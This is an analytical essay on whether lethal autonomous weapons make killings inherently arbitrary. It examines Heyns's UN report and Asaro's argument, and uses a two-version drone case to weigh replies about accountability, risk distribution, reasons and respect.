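# Autonomous weapons, the arbitrariness argument and the principle of humanity

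## What is claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a human rights expert reporting to the United Nations, set out an argument that no machine can lawfully decide to kill a person. According to this argument, a lethal decision is inherently arbitrary when a machine makes it, so every resulting death is an arbitrary deprivation of life, which human rights law forbids. Heyns also claimed that the law of war already presupposes a human decision, through the Hague Convention and the Martens Clause with its appeal to humanity.

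Heyns presents both points in paragraphs 89 and 90 of his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He credits the arbitrariness argument to the philosopher Peter Asaro. Asaro had written on the justice of robot war since at least 2008, and his article on banning autonomous weapons was about to appear in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human to decide whether to use lethal force and does not allow anyone to delegate that decision to an automated process. Heyns introduces the argument's conclusion with the words "by this argument" and does not repeat it as his own view in his conclusions or recommendations.

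According to the argument, the arbitrariness of killing by autonomous weapons is inherent and taints every resulting death. The argument therefore applies as much to a weapon that never hits a civilian as to an inaccurate one, and better engineering cannot answer it. However, a single killing by such a weapon that was not arbitrary would refute the argument as stated.

A special rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to follow one subject and report on it. These reports advise governments but do not make law. Heyns asked the Council to call on all states to declare national moratoria on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts from fields including robotics and philosophy to report within a year. He put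 the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy the weapons. When he presented the report, he told the Council that a decision to let machines kill people "deserves a collective pause worldwide", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

A pause is milder than the argument seems to require. If every killing by machine violates the right to life, no later framework could permit any. Heyns knew that other critics wanted a blanket ban, but he did not join them. He thought it foreseeable that the weapons could comply with the law in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. The framework he hoped for still does not exist. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding its legal nature.

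### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns used the term "lethal autonomous robotics" but defined it in nearly the same words. He pointed out that the US Department of Defense and the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch both endorsed the definition, although they disagreed about what to do with the weapons.

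The definition depends on what a weapon does. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if people make every decision about targets and force, and that an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that many weapons armies have had for decades already meet the standard definition, including missiles that home in on radar transmitters, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines. They consider this definition too broad for most purposes and propose a base definition to which lawyers or engineers can add the detail their task needs.

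If the arbitrariness argument is sound, it applies to landmines as well as to sophisticated software, because a landmine also kills without anyone deciding, at that moment, that this person should die. Heyns, following Asaro, comes close to accepting this when he counts the machine's lack of morality and mortality among the reasons states banned landmines. The argument does not cover a naval gun that fires at incoming missiles. The gun is autonomous on the standard definition, but its targets are objects, and the argument concerns decisions to kill people.

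The breadth also explains why sources appear to disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist. Heyns wrote in 2013 that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but he listed several systems in use that could detect and attack missiles or radars by themselves. By September 2026 there were growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The technology has changed, but the answer also depends on which systems one counts.

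Heyns warns that "autonomous" here implies nothing like free will or moral agency. He describes a robot as a machine with sensors, a processor that determines how to respond to what they detect, and parts that carry out the response. He distinguishes autonomous systems, which can work in open and unpredictable surroundings, from automatic ones such as household appliances, which need a structured setting. (A landmine looks automatic by that test but meets the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, so the two usages are not quite consistent.) When someone speaks of a machine's "decision" to kill, the word need only mean a process that begins with sensor data and ends in an attack or no attack.

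### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe people's role in this process in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force; Heyns put the armed drones of 2013 in this group. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without such supervision.

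The middle arrangement raises the most problems. Heyns doubted that the power to stop a machine is always meaningful, since its processing may take nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind it. In such conditions, he wrote, people are in effect out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, makes a similar point with a sentry gun that fires at anything that moves within an area and that a commander can switch on and off. According to the entry, the off switch does not put a human on the loop in any useful sense, because the gun both selects and attacks, and no person can watch and react at its speed.

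The same entry calls weapons with a human on the loop "semi-autonomous". The US definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote in full, explicitly counts weapons as autonomous when operators can override them but need not approve each attack. The US definition suits this question better because Asaro requires a human decision to use lethal force, and a supervisor who merely fails to press a button in time has not clearly made one.

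Having a person in the loop does not guarantee human judgment, since an officer with two seconds and a blurred image may approve a strike without having judged anything. Many critics therefore ask for meaningful human control, the standard that a person must have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. People are still involved when a weapon works out of the loop. Heyns speaks of a "wider loop" in which humans set the system's goals, decide to activate it and, if necessary, deactivate it.

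A hypothetical case shows the difference between these arrangements. An armed drone searches a marked area for thirty minutes for people carrying rifles. A commander has chosen the area, the period and the description of the targets, and has ordered the launch. In version A, the drone sends an image of each person it finds to an officer, who approves or refuses the strike. In version B, the drone attacks anyone its software classifies as carrying a rifle, and nobody approves the strike. Both versions use the same aircraft, sensors and software.

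Version A has a human in the loop and version B does not. Giving someone an abort button in version B would put a human on the loop, but the drone would still be an autonomous weapon.

For purposes of definition, governments have largely rejected the argument that the commander in version B selected the targets by describing them in advance. They discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS), still counted a system as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The group agreed on a final characterization in September 2026, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

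In an unofficial United Nations transcript of the group's closing session, the chair explained more precisely which systems the definition covers. A system is judged by what it is capable of, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between attacks in which the planners choose a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation, and attacks in which they give the system a class of targets within which it determines what to attack. "People carrying rifles" is a class, so the definition covers the drone in version B. The definition cannot settle whether the commander's earlier decision is enough of a human decision to keep the killing from being arbitrary, which is a moral and legal question.

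### Two bodies of law

The argument draws on two branches of international law. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, where it allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters but aims to limit the damage. Human rights law protects people in peace and in war, and its central text on killing, Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. Heyns stresses that governments may not suspend the right to life and that arbitrary killing is unlawful in armed conflict as well as in peacetime.

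Whether the drone may lawfully attack a person carrying a rifle depends on the setting. On a battlefield, the law may permit the attack because the person is an enemy fighter. In a town at peace, carrying a rifle does not justify killing someone, and police may use lethal force only when necessary to protect life.

Asaro finds the requirement of a human decision in humanitarian law, but he takes the term "arbitrary deprivation of life" from human rights law. A reader may accept that commanders are expected to be human under humanitarian law and still ask why a breach of that expectation should make a death arbitrary under the Covenant.

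Three rules of humanitarian law recur throughout the debate:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to direct attacks only at the former and at other military targets. A rifle is poor evidence by itself, since a farmer or a hunter may carry one. Heyns adds that a machine would have difficulty recognising that a soldier is surrendering, or is wounded and out of the fight.
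- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker must judge this beforehand, and the value of a target shifts as the fighting goes on. A strike that was proportionate in the drone's fifth minute may not be so in its twentieth, when a family has stopped beside the target.
- **Precautions** require attackers to take feasible care to spare civilians, for instance by checking what the target is and by calling off a strike when the check fails.

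### Whether machines can, and whether they should

Heyns asks whether autonomous weapons can comply with rules like these and, separately, whether machines should hold the power of life and death even if they can. Public argument about "killer robots" often treats these as one question.

On the first, Heyns finds considerations on both sides. Proportionality relies on notions such as common sense, good faith and the judgement of a reasonable commander, and he leaves open whether anyone can translate these into a program. Sensors are limited, and in many modern conflicts only a person's conduct shows whether he is a fighter, so identifying fighters requires some judgement of intentions. But human soldiers do not set a high standard. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unknown figure from an instinct for survival, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Heyns mentions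 the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Heyns also notes a suggestion that armies might have a duty to use machines that complied better than people.

He answers that it depends on the task. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the standard, but one that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. The question is about performance, so test results and combat records are directly relevant.

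For the second question, Heyns asks his readers to assume that the weapons comply with humanitarian law and save lives on average, and then to consider whether it is still inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. He extends the question to everyone the weapons might attack, including enemy fighters. He calls it overriding because, if machines may not have this power, no level of technical competence can justify their use. He thinks the objection rests on a belief that some human being must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost.

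Only this second question concerns arbitrariness in principle, though the word "arbitrary" is used in discussing both. When Heyns discusses policing, he warns that autonomous weapons create a risk of arbitrary deprivation of life because they would have difficulty meeting the stricter demands of human rights law. This warning is about performance, so it might not apply to a sufficiently capable machine. The argument he takes from Asaro applies however well the machine performs. Evidence that machines misidentify people therefore supports the warning about policing but has no bearing on Asaro's argument.

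Heyns also objects that governments might go to war more readily if they risked no soldiers of their own, and that victims might find nobody a court could hold responsible. Either objection could justify strict limits on autonomous weapons even if the arbitrariness argument failed.

The drone case separates the arbitrariness argument from questions of performance. Suppose that in an armed conflict both versions find and kill the same man, an enemy fighter with a rifle and no civilians near him. The sensors gathered the same evidence, and both attacks satisfy the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to the arbitrariness argument, his death still violates his right to life in version B but need not in version A. The only difference is the officer's approval, so a defender of the argument has to explain what that approval contributes when it doesn't change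 who dies or why he was a lawful target.

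## The philosophical case that machine killing is always arbitrary

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that an attack is legitimate only if a responsible person has considered the case and decided to use lethal force. The officer's approval supplies that decision. Without it, nobody may kill the man, even if he is an enemy fighter with no civilians near him. Asaro does not set out the steps of his argument in one place, but they are roughly as follows.

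1. Soldiers cannot apply the law of war mechanically. Distinction and proportionality take interpretation and judgement in every new situation.
2. A person whose basic rights are at stake has a right to due process, which is a right to have human beings deliberate about the rules and about how they fit the case.
3. Human judgement is constitutive of justice. A procedure that lacks it does not count as justice, however good its results.
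4. Authority to use lethal force passes only from one responsible agent to another, and a machine is not a responsible agent.
5. Therefore nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. A person must make it in each case.
6. A decision to kill is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and nothing can guarantee that without human control, supervision and responsibility.
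7. Therefore killing without human judgement is immoral, and the law should forbid it.

### From the courtroom to the battlefield

Asaro illustrates the need for interpretation with civilians who join the fighting. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to support one side against the other. A man who shoots at soldiers to defend his family from an unlawful attack does not meet the last condition, so he keeps his protection, but a soldier has to understand why he is shooting to recognise this. Asaro contrasts such judgements with chess, where the rules leave nothing to interpret, and doubts that anyone could write the judgements into a program.

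Doubts of that kind cannot show that machines should never decide, because the doubts would disappear if a program interpreted such situations well. Asaro recognizes this and, like Heyns, treats whether machines ought to make these decisions as a separate, moral question, which he approaches through the courts.

Asaro describes due process as the right to question the rules and their application to one's own case, and to appeal to human understanding. A program that replaced judges, lawyers and juries would undermine that right even if it made fewer mistakes than they do. Even a program that predicted every jury's verdict perfectly would not have tried anyone, because a trial consists of people hearing the evidence and answering for their conclusion. Asaro therefore holds that there is "no measure of performance" at which we should accept a machine in a human's place. Heyns similarly wrote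 in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that even if lawyers could not tell a program's rulings from a judge's, we would still see justice as something that computers cannot dispense.

Unlike a defendant in court, though, the enemy fighter in version A gets no hearing, cannot question the rule that makes him a target, and probably does not know that an officer is looking at his picture. Heyns concedes that decisions in war are different because they respond to an emergency. Asaro connects war and courts through his reading of the rule of distinction. He thinks the rule requires soldiers to consider the lives an attack would end, as well as to sort people into fighters and civilians, and that only a person can give this consideration. If he is right, the fighter in version B is denied consideration he was owed. But someone who thinks the rule exists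 only to protect civilians will think he was owed none, and the comparison with courts does not settle which view is right.

Asaro's claim about delegation does not depend on courts. Armies hand authority down from the commander-in-chief to the private, with a responsible person holding it at each level. An officer who passes a duty to a subordinate must still oversee how the subordinate carries it out. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so in his view no officer can pass a duty to one.

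If a machine could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, he would keep the benefit of its accuracy by having it advise the soldier. He accepts human approval only if the person has time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result. Someone who presses a button to confirm targets as they stream past on a screen "may be no better than an automaton". Version A therefore meets his standard only if the officer can really judge each image.

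These conditions do not quite fit an argument about machines as such. The hurried officer goes wrong by acting without enough thought or knowledge, and being human does not make up for that. If thought, knowledge and accountability make a decision to kill legitimate, then it matters how much of each went into the whole attack, including the planning.

### What Asaro wrote and what Heyns reported

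The word "arbitrary" appears in only two passages of the published article. In the first, Asaro asks how anyone could ensure that a killing is not arbitrary without human judgement. In the closing pages, he answers that there is "no way to guarantee" this unless people control, supervise and answer for the use of force.

In 2013 Heyns attributed a stronger claim to Asaro, that non-human decisions to use lethal force are "inherently arbitrary". Heyns was citing a draft, and the phrase does not appear in the published article, so it may come from the draft or be Heyns's own. He repeated it in 2017, citing the page of the published version where Asaro only asks his question. By then Heyns also listed the inherent arbitrariness of autonomous targeting among his own reasons for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons.

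A killing that no human controlled might not be arbitrary, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Similarly, a company's unaudited accounts may be honest, even though nobody can guarantee that they are. A single non-arbitrary killing of this kind would refute the claim that Heyns reported, but not Asaro's, which is about what an attacker must be able to guarantee before killing.

Asaro's version is easier to defend for this reason, but human control does not guarantee anything either, since an officer may be careless or prejudiced. He can claim at most that human control is necessary, and someone could reply that thorough testing gives better assurance than an officer's glance at a screen. Asaro would reject this reply because he regards human review as a moral requirement in itself. That position relies on his premises about justice and delegation, and calling machine killing "arbitrary"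 adds little to them.

Heyns offers an argument that might lead to the stronger claim. He argues that people cannot delegate a power they do not have, and that humans have no authority to use force without applying their minds. A commander who leaves the decision to a machine is then delegating an authority he never had, the authority to kill without thought. The argument is valid, but whether it applies to version B depends on whether the commander applied his mind before the launch.

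### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

In law, an arbitrary killing is roughly an unlawful one, so whether a death in version B is legally arbitrary depends on treaties and rulings. Outside the law, people call a decision arbitrary when it is inconsistent, unpredictable or made for no reason, or when whoever made it is accountable to nobody.

Version B is more consistent, because a drone with the same software and sensor data will normally do the same thing every time. In version A, two officers may disagree about the same image, and one officer may decide differently late in a shift. Heyns rejects the suggestion that computers are therefore the surest way to avoid arbitrariness. He replies that situations in war seldom repeat and that systems that learn may come to behave differently from one another. He adds that consistency is not a virtue in itself, since genocide is also consistent.

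Heyns's warnings about complexity and learning are reasonable, but they apply to some systems more than others. An army could freeze the software before launch and use the drone only in surroundings where it had been tested. We would need experiments to find out whether machines are less predictable than people. Heyns is right about genocide, but his example implies that a killing can be perfectly consistent and still gravely wrong, so inconsistency can't be the inherent fault of killing by machine.

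Consistency can even make errors worse. If a thousand employers each reject applicants for a different foolish reason, someone rejected by one can try the next. If they all buy the same screening program, an applicant with the wrong quirk will fail everywhere. If an army installs one classifier in all its drones and the classifier mistakes a shepherd's staff for a rifle, every drone is a danger to every shepherd. An employer who rejects someone on a whim may wrong nobody, because no applicant has a right to that particular job, but everybody has a right not to be killed without justification. This is a serious objection to using one piece of software widely, but it concerns mistaken attacks, and the man in the drone case really was a fighter.

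Whether reasons guided the attack depends on how strict a standard one applies. The man was an enemy fighter, which was a good reason to attack him. The drone attacked because its sensors detected a rifle, and the commander had chosen rifles as the sign of a fighter because fighters in that area carry them. If the drone had reacted to long shadows instead, it might have killed the same man by luck, and his death would have been arbitrary in an obvious sense. Testing could expose that fault, and engineers could correct it.

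A stricter view is that a decision-maker acts on a reason only if it understands the reason and can weigh it against others. Heyns writes that machines have no understanding of the importance of life or of what it means to take it. If so, the drone in version B does not act on reasons, and greater accuracy would not change that. On this view, killing by machines without understanding is inherently arbitrary. But a defender of the argument still has to show why understanding is needed when the weapon selects a target, if the person who launched it already had that understanding. Philosophers have tried to show this by appealing to reasons, respect or dignity.

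Of the meanings of "arbitrary", unaccountable power is the closest to Asaro's concern with due process. Heyns fears a return to an "anonymous exercise of power" that nobody has to justify. The philosopher Robert Sparrow expressed this fear in a well-known argument. According to Sparrow, the designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for an unlawful killing, because they built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict. The commander is not responsible either, because she did not control what it did, and nobody can sensibly punish the machine.

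Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's argument by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own choices and may be too young to be fully responsible, but the commanders who armed them and led them into action are plainly responsible for the people the children kill. The same should hold for those who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon. Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may leave nobody to blame. If a bridge built to a reasonable standard collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths are nobody's fault, and the same would be true of deaths caused by some malfunctions of a well-designed weapon.

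In version B a known commander chose the area, the period and the targets. As Heyns pointed out in 2013, engineers can also program a robot to leave a digital trail, which may allow better scrutiny than soldiers usually receive. An army might still protect the commander, as armies sometimes protect soldiers. The power in version B would then be unaccountable because of how the army handles such cases, and the same fault could occur in version A.

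### Fewer wrongful deaths

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 of every 100 people killed by a human force are civilians whom nobody had a right to attack, compared with 2 of every 100 killed by an autonomous force. By the usual count, the autonomous force is better because it kills three fewer such civilians per 100 deaths.

Under the argument that Heyns reported, the human force is responsible for at least 5 arbitrary deaths and the autonomous force for 100, because its killings of the 98 fighters also count as arbitrary. The autonomous force's figure would still be 100 if the machines made no errors. If the human force became so careless that half the people it killed were civilians, every killing by the machines would still count as arbitrary, but only half of those by the humans would.

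Someone can accept this and still hold that machine killing is always arbitrary. Heyns compares the argument with the ban on torture, which human rights law upholds even where torture might save lives. He says that rights are not about numbers. The comparison shows that a principle can be sound even if following it leads to more deaths, but not that this principle is sound. Most people can explain why torture is wrong without appealing to the ban, whereas whether it is wrong for a machine to kill a lawful target is still in dispute.

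Armies also have to choose between principle and saving lives less often than one would think from the numbers. In version A the drone proposes each attack and the officer can only approve or refuse. If the software alone would have killed two civilians, an officer with a veto normally cannot increase that number and might reduce it. Delay can lead to deaths, since a bystander may walk into range or a fighter may escape and kill someone. But where there is time and a working radio link, an army can have most of the machine's accuracy and still leave the decision to a person. Armies do face the choice when the fighting is too fast for approval or the enemy has cut communications, and Heyns lists both among the reasons they want autonomy.

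Simpson and Müller argue that the fair distribution of risk is what matters. They agree with their opponents that a benefit to many people does not justify victimising a few. They ask whether the use of these weapons could be justified to each person it puts at risk.

Simpson and Müller imagine country B sending machines to fight in place of soldiers. Its soldiers are now safe, but a machine could malfunction and kill civilians in country A, a new danger they never agreed to. Country B seems to have moved its own risk onto them. To test this, Simpson and Müller compare policies for a population of 20 million. The first two come from the philosopher James Lenman.

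| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is unfair to a million people because it multiplies their risk by five for the benefit of the rest. Under policy G, some people gain more than others, but everyone's risk falls. Dividing the same total gain equally would be fairer still. Autonomous weapons cannot achieve this, because they can take soldiers off the battlefield but not civilians.

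Simpson and Müller think the weapons can resemble policy G if the risk of wrongful death for country A's civilians is lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as technology allows. They compare the civilians to villagers who live below a new dam. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

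The drop from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100 may not meet the first condition, because those figures are shares of the people killed, and civilians care about their chance of being killed at all. If an army with cheap, expendable machines kills 300 people where it would otherwise have killed 100, it kills 6 civilians instead of 5. Heyns similarly warned in 2013 that even if each conflict caused fewer casualties, the total might rise.

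Uniform software could also concentrate the remaining errors on one group, such as shepherds. The average civilian may then be safer while shepherds are in more danger than before, as under policy F. Simpson and Müller require justification to each person, so their first condition ought to hold for every identifiable group and not only on average.

Simpson and Müller do not claim that meeting both conditions makes the weapons permissible overall, since the weapons might, for instance, make it too easy for governments to go to war. They also assume that enemy fighters have no complaint about being killed. Asaro and Heyns reject that assumption for cases where a machine selects the target. Simpson and Müller give good reason to think an army could use such weapons fairly towards civilians, but the claim that a lawful target has his own complaint needs a separate answer.

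### Whether someone has already decided

An obvious reply to the arbitrariness argument is that people did decide in version B, only earlier. Programmers decided what the software would treat as a rifle. The commander decided where the drone would search, for how long and for whom, and ordered the launch knowing that people would probably die.

The claim about delegation is vulnerable to the reply that if a machine is not an agent and so cannot receive a commander's authority, it cannot take over his decision either. The authority and the responsibility then seem to stay with him. Asaro himself says that we hold an operator responsible for switching on a cruise control or an autopilot, and for whether it was appropriate to do so. Someone who launches version B has also switched on an automated system. Asaro needs to explain why switching on the system counts as operating it in the car but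 as giving up a decision in the war.

He could answer that a decision to launch is not a decision about the people who die. The principle he wants in a treaty would require a person to consider the lives at stake, with good information, and to make a new decision each time anyone uses force. Heyns develops this idea, arguing that whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in advance, on the basis of hypothetical situations, and cannot fully know what will be happening when the weapon fires. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty. Many people think a legislature violates the right to life when it orders courts to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, because no judge can then consider whether a particular defendant should live.

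The officer in version A can look at the image, see that the attack would be lawful, and still refuse it. Heyns describes this as a second threshold, since force must be legal and a human being must then also find it warranted in the particular case. In version B, nobody can make that judgment once the drone has found the man.

But the comparison is weaker in war than in court. A judge must consider the individual before passing sentence. In armed conflict, as Heyns acknowledges, commanders may target categories of people based on status or conduct, without showing that each person poses an immediate threat. A commander who orders an ambush on an enemy unit also makes a decision about a category. The ambush is not identical to an attack by an autonomous weapon, because the soldiers could still hold their fire. But the law does not require them to examine each target's circumstances first,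 and few people would call the resulting deaths arbitrary for that reason.

Heyns concedes a good deal to the objection elsewhere in the same article. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon into an area where there are no civilians, he writes, the person who chose the area has already made the decisions about distinction and proportionality. He calls this an exercise of human control from the "wider loop", a phrase that in 2013 only described the part people would still play but in 2017 describes something that can count as control. Similarly, if a weapon uses facial recognition to find a particular person, the programmer who identified that person made the distinction, though a long delay before the attack could change the assessment. He thinks programming might even be enough if people can also override the machine and have time to do so. On this view, deliberation must occur somewhere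 in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every release of force.

This differs greatly from Asaro's requirement, and it changes what the arbitrariness argument can claim. Suppose the commander has just watched an empty stretch of desert, seen an armed enemy patrol enter it, and launched version B for thirty minutes. He knows almost everything the approving officer would know. Now suppose he sends the same drone to search a whole province for a month. He cannot know who will be carrying a rifle in the third week, or why. The drone is an autonomous weapon in both cases, but the claim that no human decided on the deaths is plausible only in the second.

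Heyns can keep the phrase "inherently arbitrary" by applying it only to weapons he calls fully autonomous, meaning those without meaningful human control. The claim is then much easier to defend, because it says that killing is arbitrary when humans have not sufficiently decided on it. But it now depends on how much human decision is sufficient. Heyns mentions closeness in space and time, which is a matter of degree. He thinks, for example, that humans could have meaningful control over a weapon that enters a building soon after launch to attack one commander whom a human has identified.

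Asaro could refuse the concession and insist on a decision for each use of force, but he would then have to define a single use of force. Heyns notes that commanders must judge proportionality for an attack as a whole, not for each engagement within it. If the drone's thirty minutes count as one attack, the commander made a decision about it, but he did not if each shot is a separate use of force. Asaro's wording supports counting each shot separately, because he wants a decision about the lives at stake. But that reading may also rule out weapons that few people consider arbitrary.

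### Landmines and artillery

The argument also applies to landmines, since the person who laid a mine may have left years before it kills anyone. Asaro lists mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, and defenders of the argument can accept this implication. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997, in which states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, may seem to support the argument.

But the ban on anti-personnel mines can also be explained by their indiscriminate effects. In 2013 Heyns based the ban partly on the machine's lack of morality and mortality, but he also cited the mine treaty as an example of a ban on weapons with indiscriminate effects. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, which is a sufficient reason to ban it but would not apply to a machine that could. In 2017 Heyns supported the ban for a third reason, the high risk of abuse, though he thought one could imagine someone using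 an anti-personnel mine in keeping with international standards. If lawful use is possible even in one case, death by mine is not inherently arbitrary.

Long-range artillery is a harder case for defenders of the argument, because few of them want to condemn it. A gun crew fires at a map reference many kilometres away. Nobody in the crew sees the people there or considers them one by one, and chance largely determines who dies. Simpson and Müller treat artillery as a standard example of indirect mass killing and remark that only a romantic attachment to medieval chivalry would lead anyone to think it unethical today. If killing people without considering them individually is arbitrary and therefore wrong, then artillery is wrong along with version B.

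Simpson and Müller report that Sparrow distinguishes the two by pointing out that an autonomous weapon is autonomous by design. A crew firing a shell decides where and when to strike, and no choice remains after that. In version B, the software makes a further choice after the launch. This is probably the best reply available, since it explains why the argument is about delegation and not about how much the attacker knows.

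Sparrow's distinction has an odd implication. Suppose only enemy fighters occupy a patch of ground, and an army could lawfully shell all of it. By Sparrow's distinction, deaths from the shelling would not be arbitrary. Now suppose the army instead uses a drone that attacks the people carrying rifles and spares the rest. The drone kills fewer people, all of whom the shells would have killed. Yet by the same distinction their deaths are arbitrary, because software selected the targets. It is hard to see how the people with rifles have suffered a new wrong when the only change is that the drone spares the others.

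A defender can answer that on such ground the commander has already decided to kill everyone present, so the drone only carries out part of his decision. But in many of the places where an army would want version B, civilians are present and shelling the whole area would be unlawful, so the commander cannot have decided to kill everyone. He has left open whether each person with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, and the software settles that question without anyone considering it.

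## Whether reasons, respect or dignity can support the argument

In the drone case, the man was an enemy fighter, the attack was lawful, and an officer looking at the same image would have approved it. Someone who thinks version B still wronged him has to name something that a human decision can give a target but software cannot. Philosophers have suggested that a killer must act for the right reasons, that enemies owe each other respect, or that killing by machine violates the target's dignity.

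### Moral judgement and rules

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. They also hoped to avoid condemning driverless cars, which most people welcome. They raise two objections, one about moral judgement and one about reasons.

*Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the objection about judgement. The argument is that a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce that judgement to a list of rules, because programmers build machines out of step-by-step instructions. Since nobody can do that, the argument goes, no weapon can exercise moral judgement.

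Purves and colleagues mostly discuss the claim about rules. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, will face cases where applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Suppose a programmer tells the drone never to attack anyone who has put down his rifle. A man then puts down his rifle to pick up a grenade launcher. The programmer can add an exception, but the revised rule may give the wrong answer in another case. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules, such as Brad Hooker, think it takes sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies.

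The claim about programming is weaker. The blog post objected in 2015 that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, without anyone writing them down. Most current AI systems learn in roughly this way. Purves and colleagues accept that they could be mistaken, but say that if they are right, their claims hold for every future machine. Any claim that something is impossible in principle would, if true, hold for every future machine, so this gives no extra reason to believe this one.

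A defender could reply that a system trained on examples only imitates judgement. That may be true, but it is no longer a complaint that the machine reaches wrong answers. Purves and colleagues concede that machines might make fewer factual mistakes, such as misidentifying a target, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. In the blog post's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement attacks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Civilians would have good reason to prefer the machine.

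Neither percentage matters for the man in the drone case, because the software selected a lawful target. The difficulty of writing down moral judgement cannot explain why an attack that was correct in every other way still wronged him.

### Killing for the right reasons

The objection about reasons might explain this. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war and killing in war are justified, has long required a right intention. Purves and colleagues think this requirement applies to each decision to kill. A soldier should attack because the target is legitimate and its defeat serves a just cause, and it is not enough that the attack happens to satisfy the rules.

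They then argue that a machine cannot act for any reason. On one philosophical account, taking something as a reason means having a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of acting. On another, it means that a consideration seems important to you when you think about the act. A drone does neither, so although its attacks may conform to what morality requires, it does not attack for the reason that morality permits it.

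Purves and colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys every rule but is not moved by moral reasons. The other is a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people from a group he hates, but who kills only lawful targets. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either of them to fight. Purves and colleagues grant that some sociopaths get through recruitment, but they think it would be much worse for a state to adopt a policy of deploying large numbers of them. They think a state that buys autonomous weapons is adopting a policy of that kind.

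But the racist soldier is a problem for the argument. Suppose the officer in version A approves the strike because he hates the man's people, although a decent officer would also have approved it. If the officer's hatred wrongs the man, human approval is no safeguard, and the man may be worse off in version A than in version B, where perhaps nobody hated him. If the hatred does not wrong him, he has no claim on his killer's motives, and it is hard to see how the drone's lack of motives could wrong him either.

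Wood (2018) argues in *Deploying Racist Soldiers* that Purves and colleagues mistake what makes an agent good for what makes an act good. This seems right as far as the target is concerned. We can think a racist soldier is a bad man, and want him out of the army, without thinking that he killed unjustly when he shot an enemy who was attacking his comrades.

Even if motives do matter to the target, *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) points out that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons. It concludes that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Reasons alone would therefore favour soldiers only if we assumed that they always acted for the right ones.

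A defender might answer that killing for good reasons is best, killing for no reason is second best and killing out of hatred is worst. Version A could then be better on average if most officers are decent. But this answer depends on what officers are like, and ranking killing by machine second best would not show that it is inherently arbitrary.

Purves and colleagues defend a weaker conclusion than that of the arbitrariness argument. They think there is always a serious reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Someone who thinks that every killing by machine violates the right to life could not accept that fewer mistakes would justify such killings.

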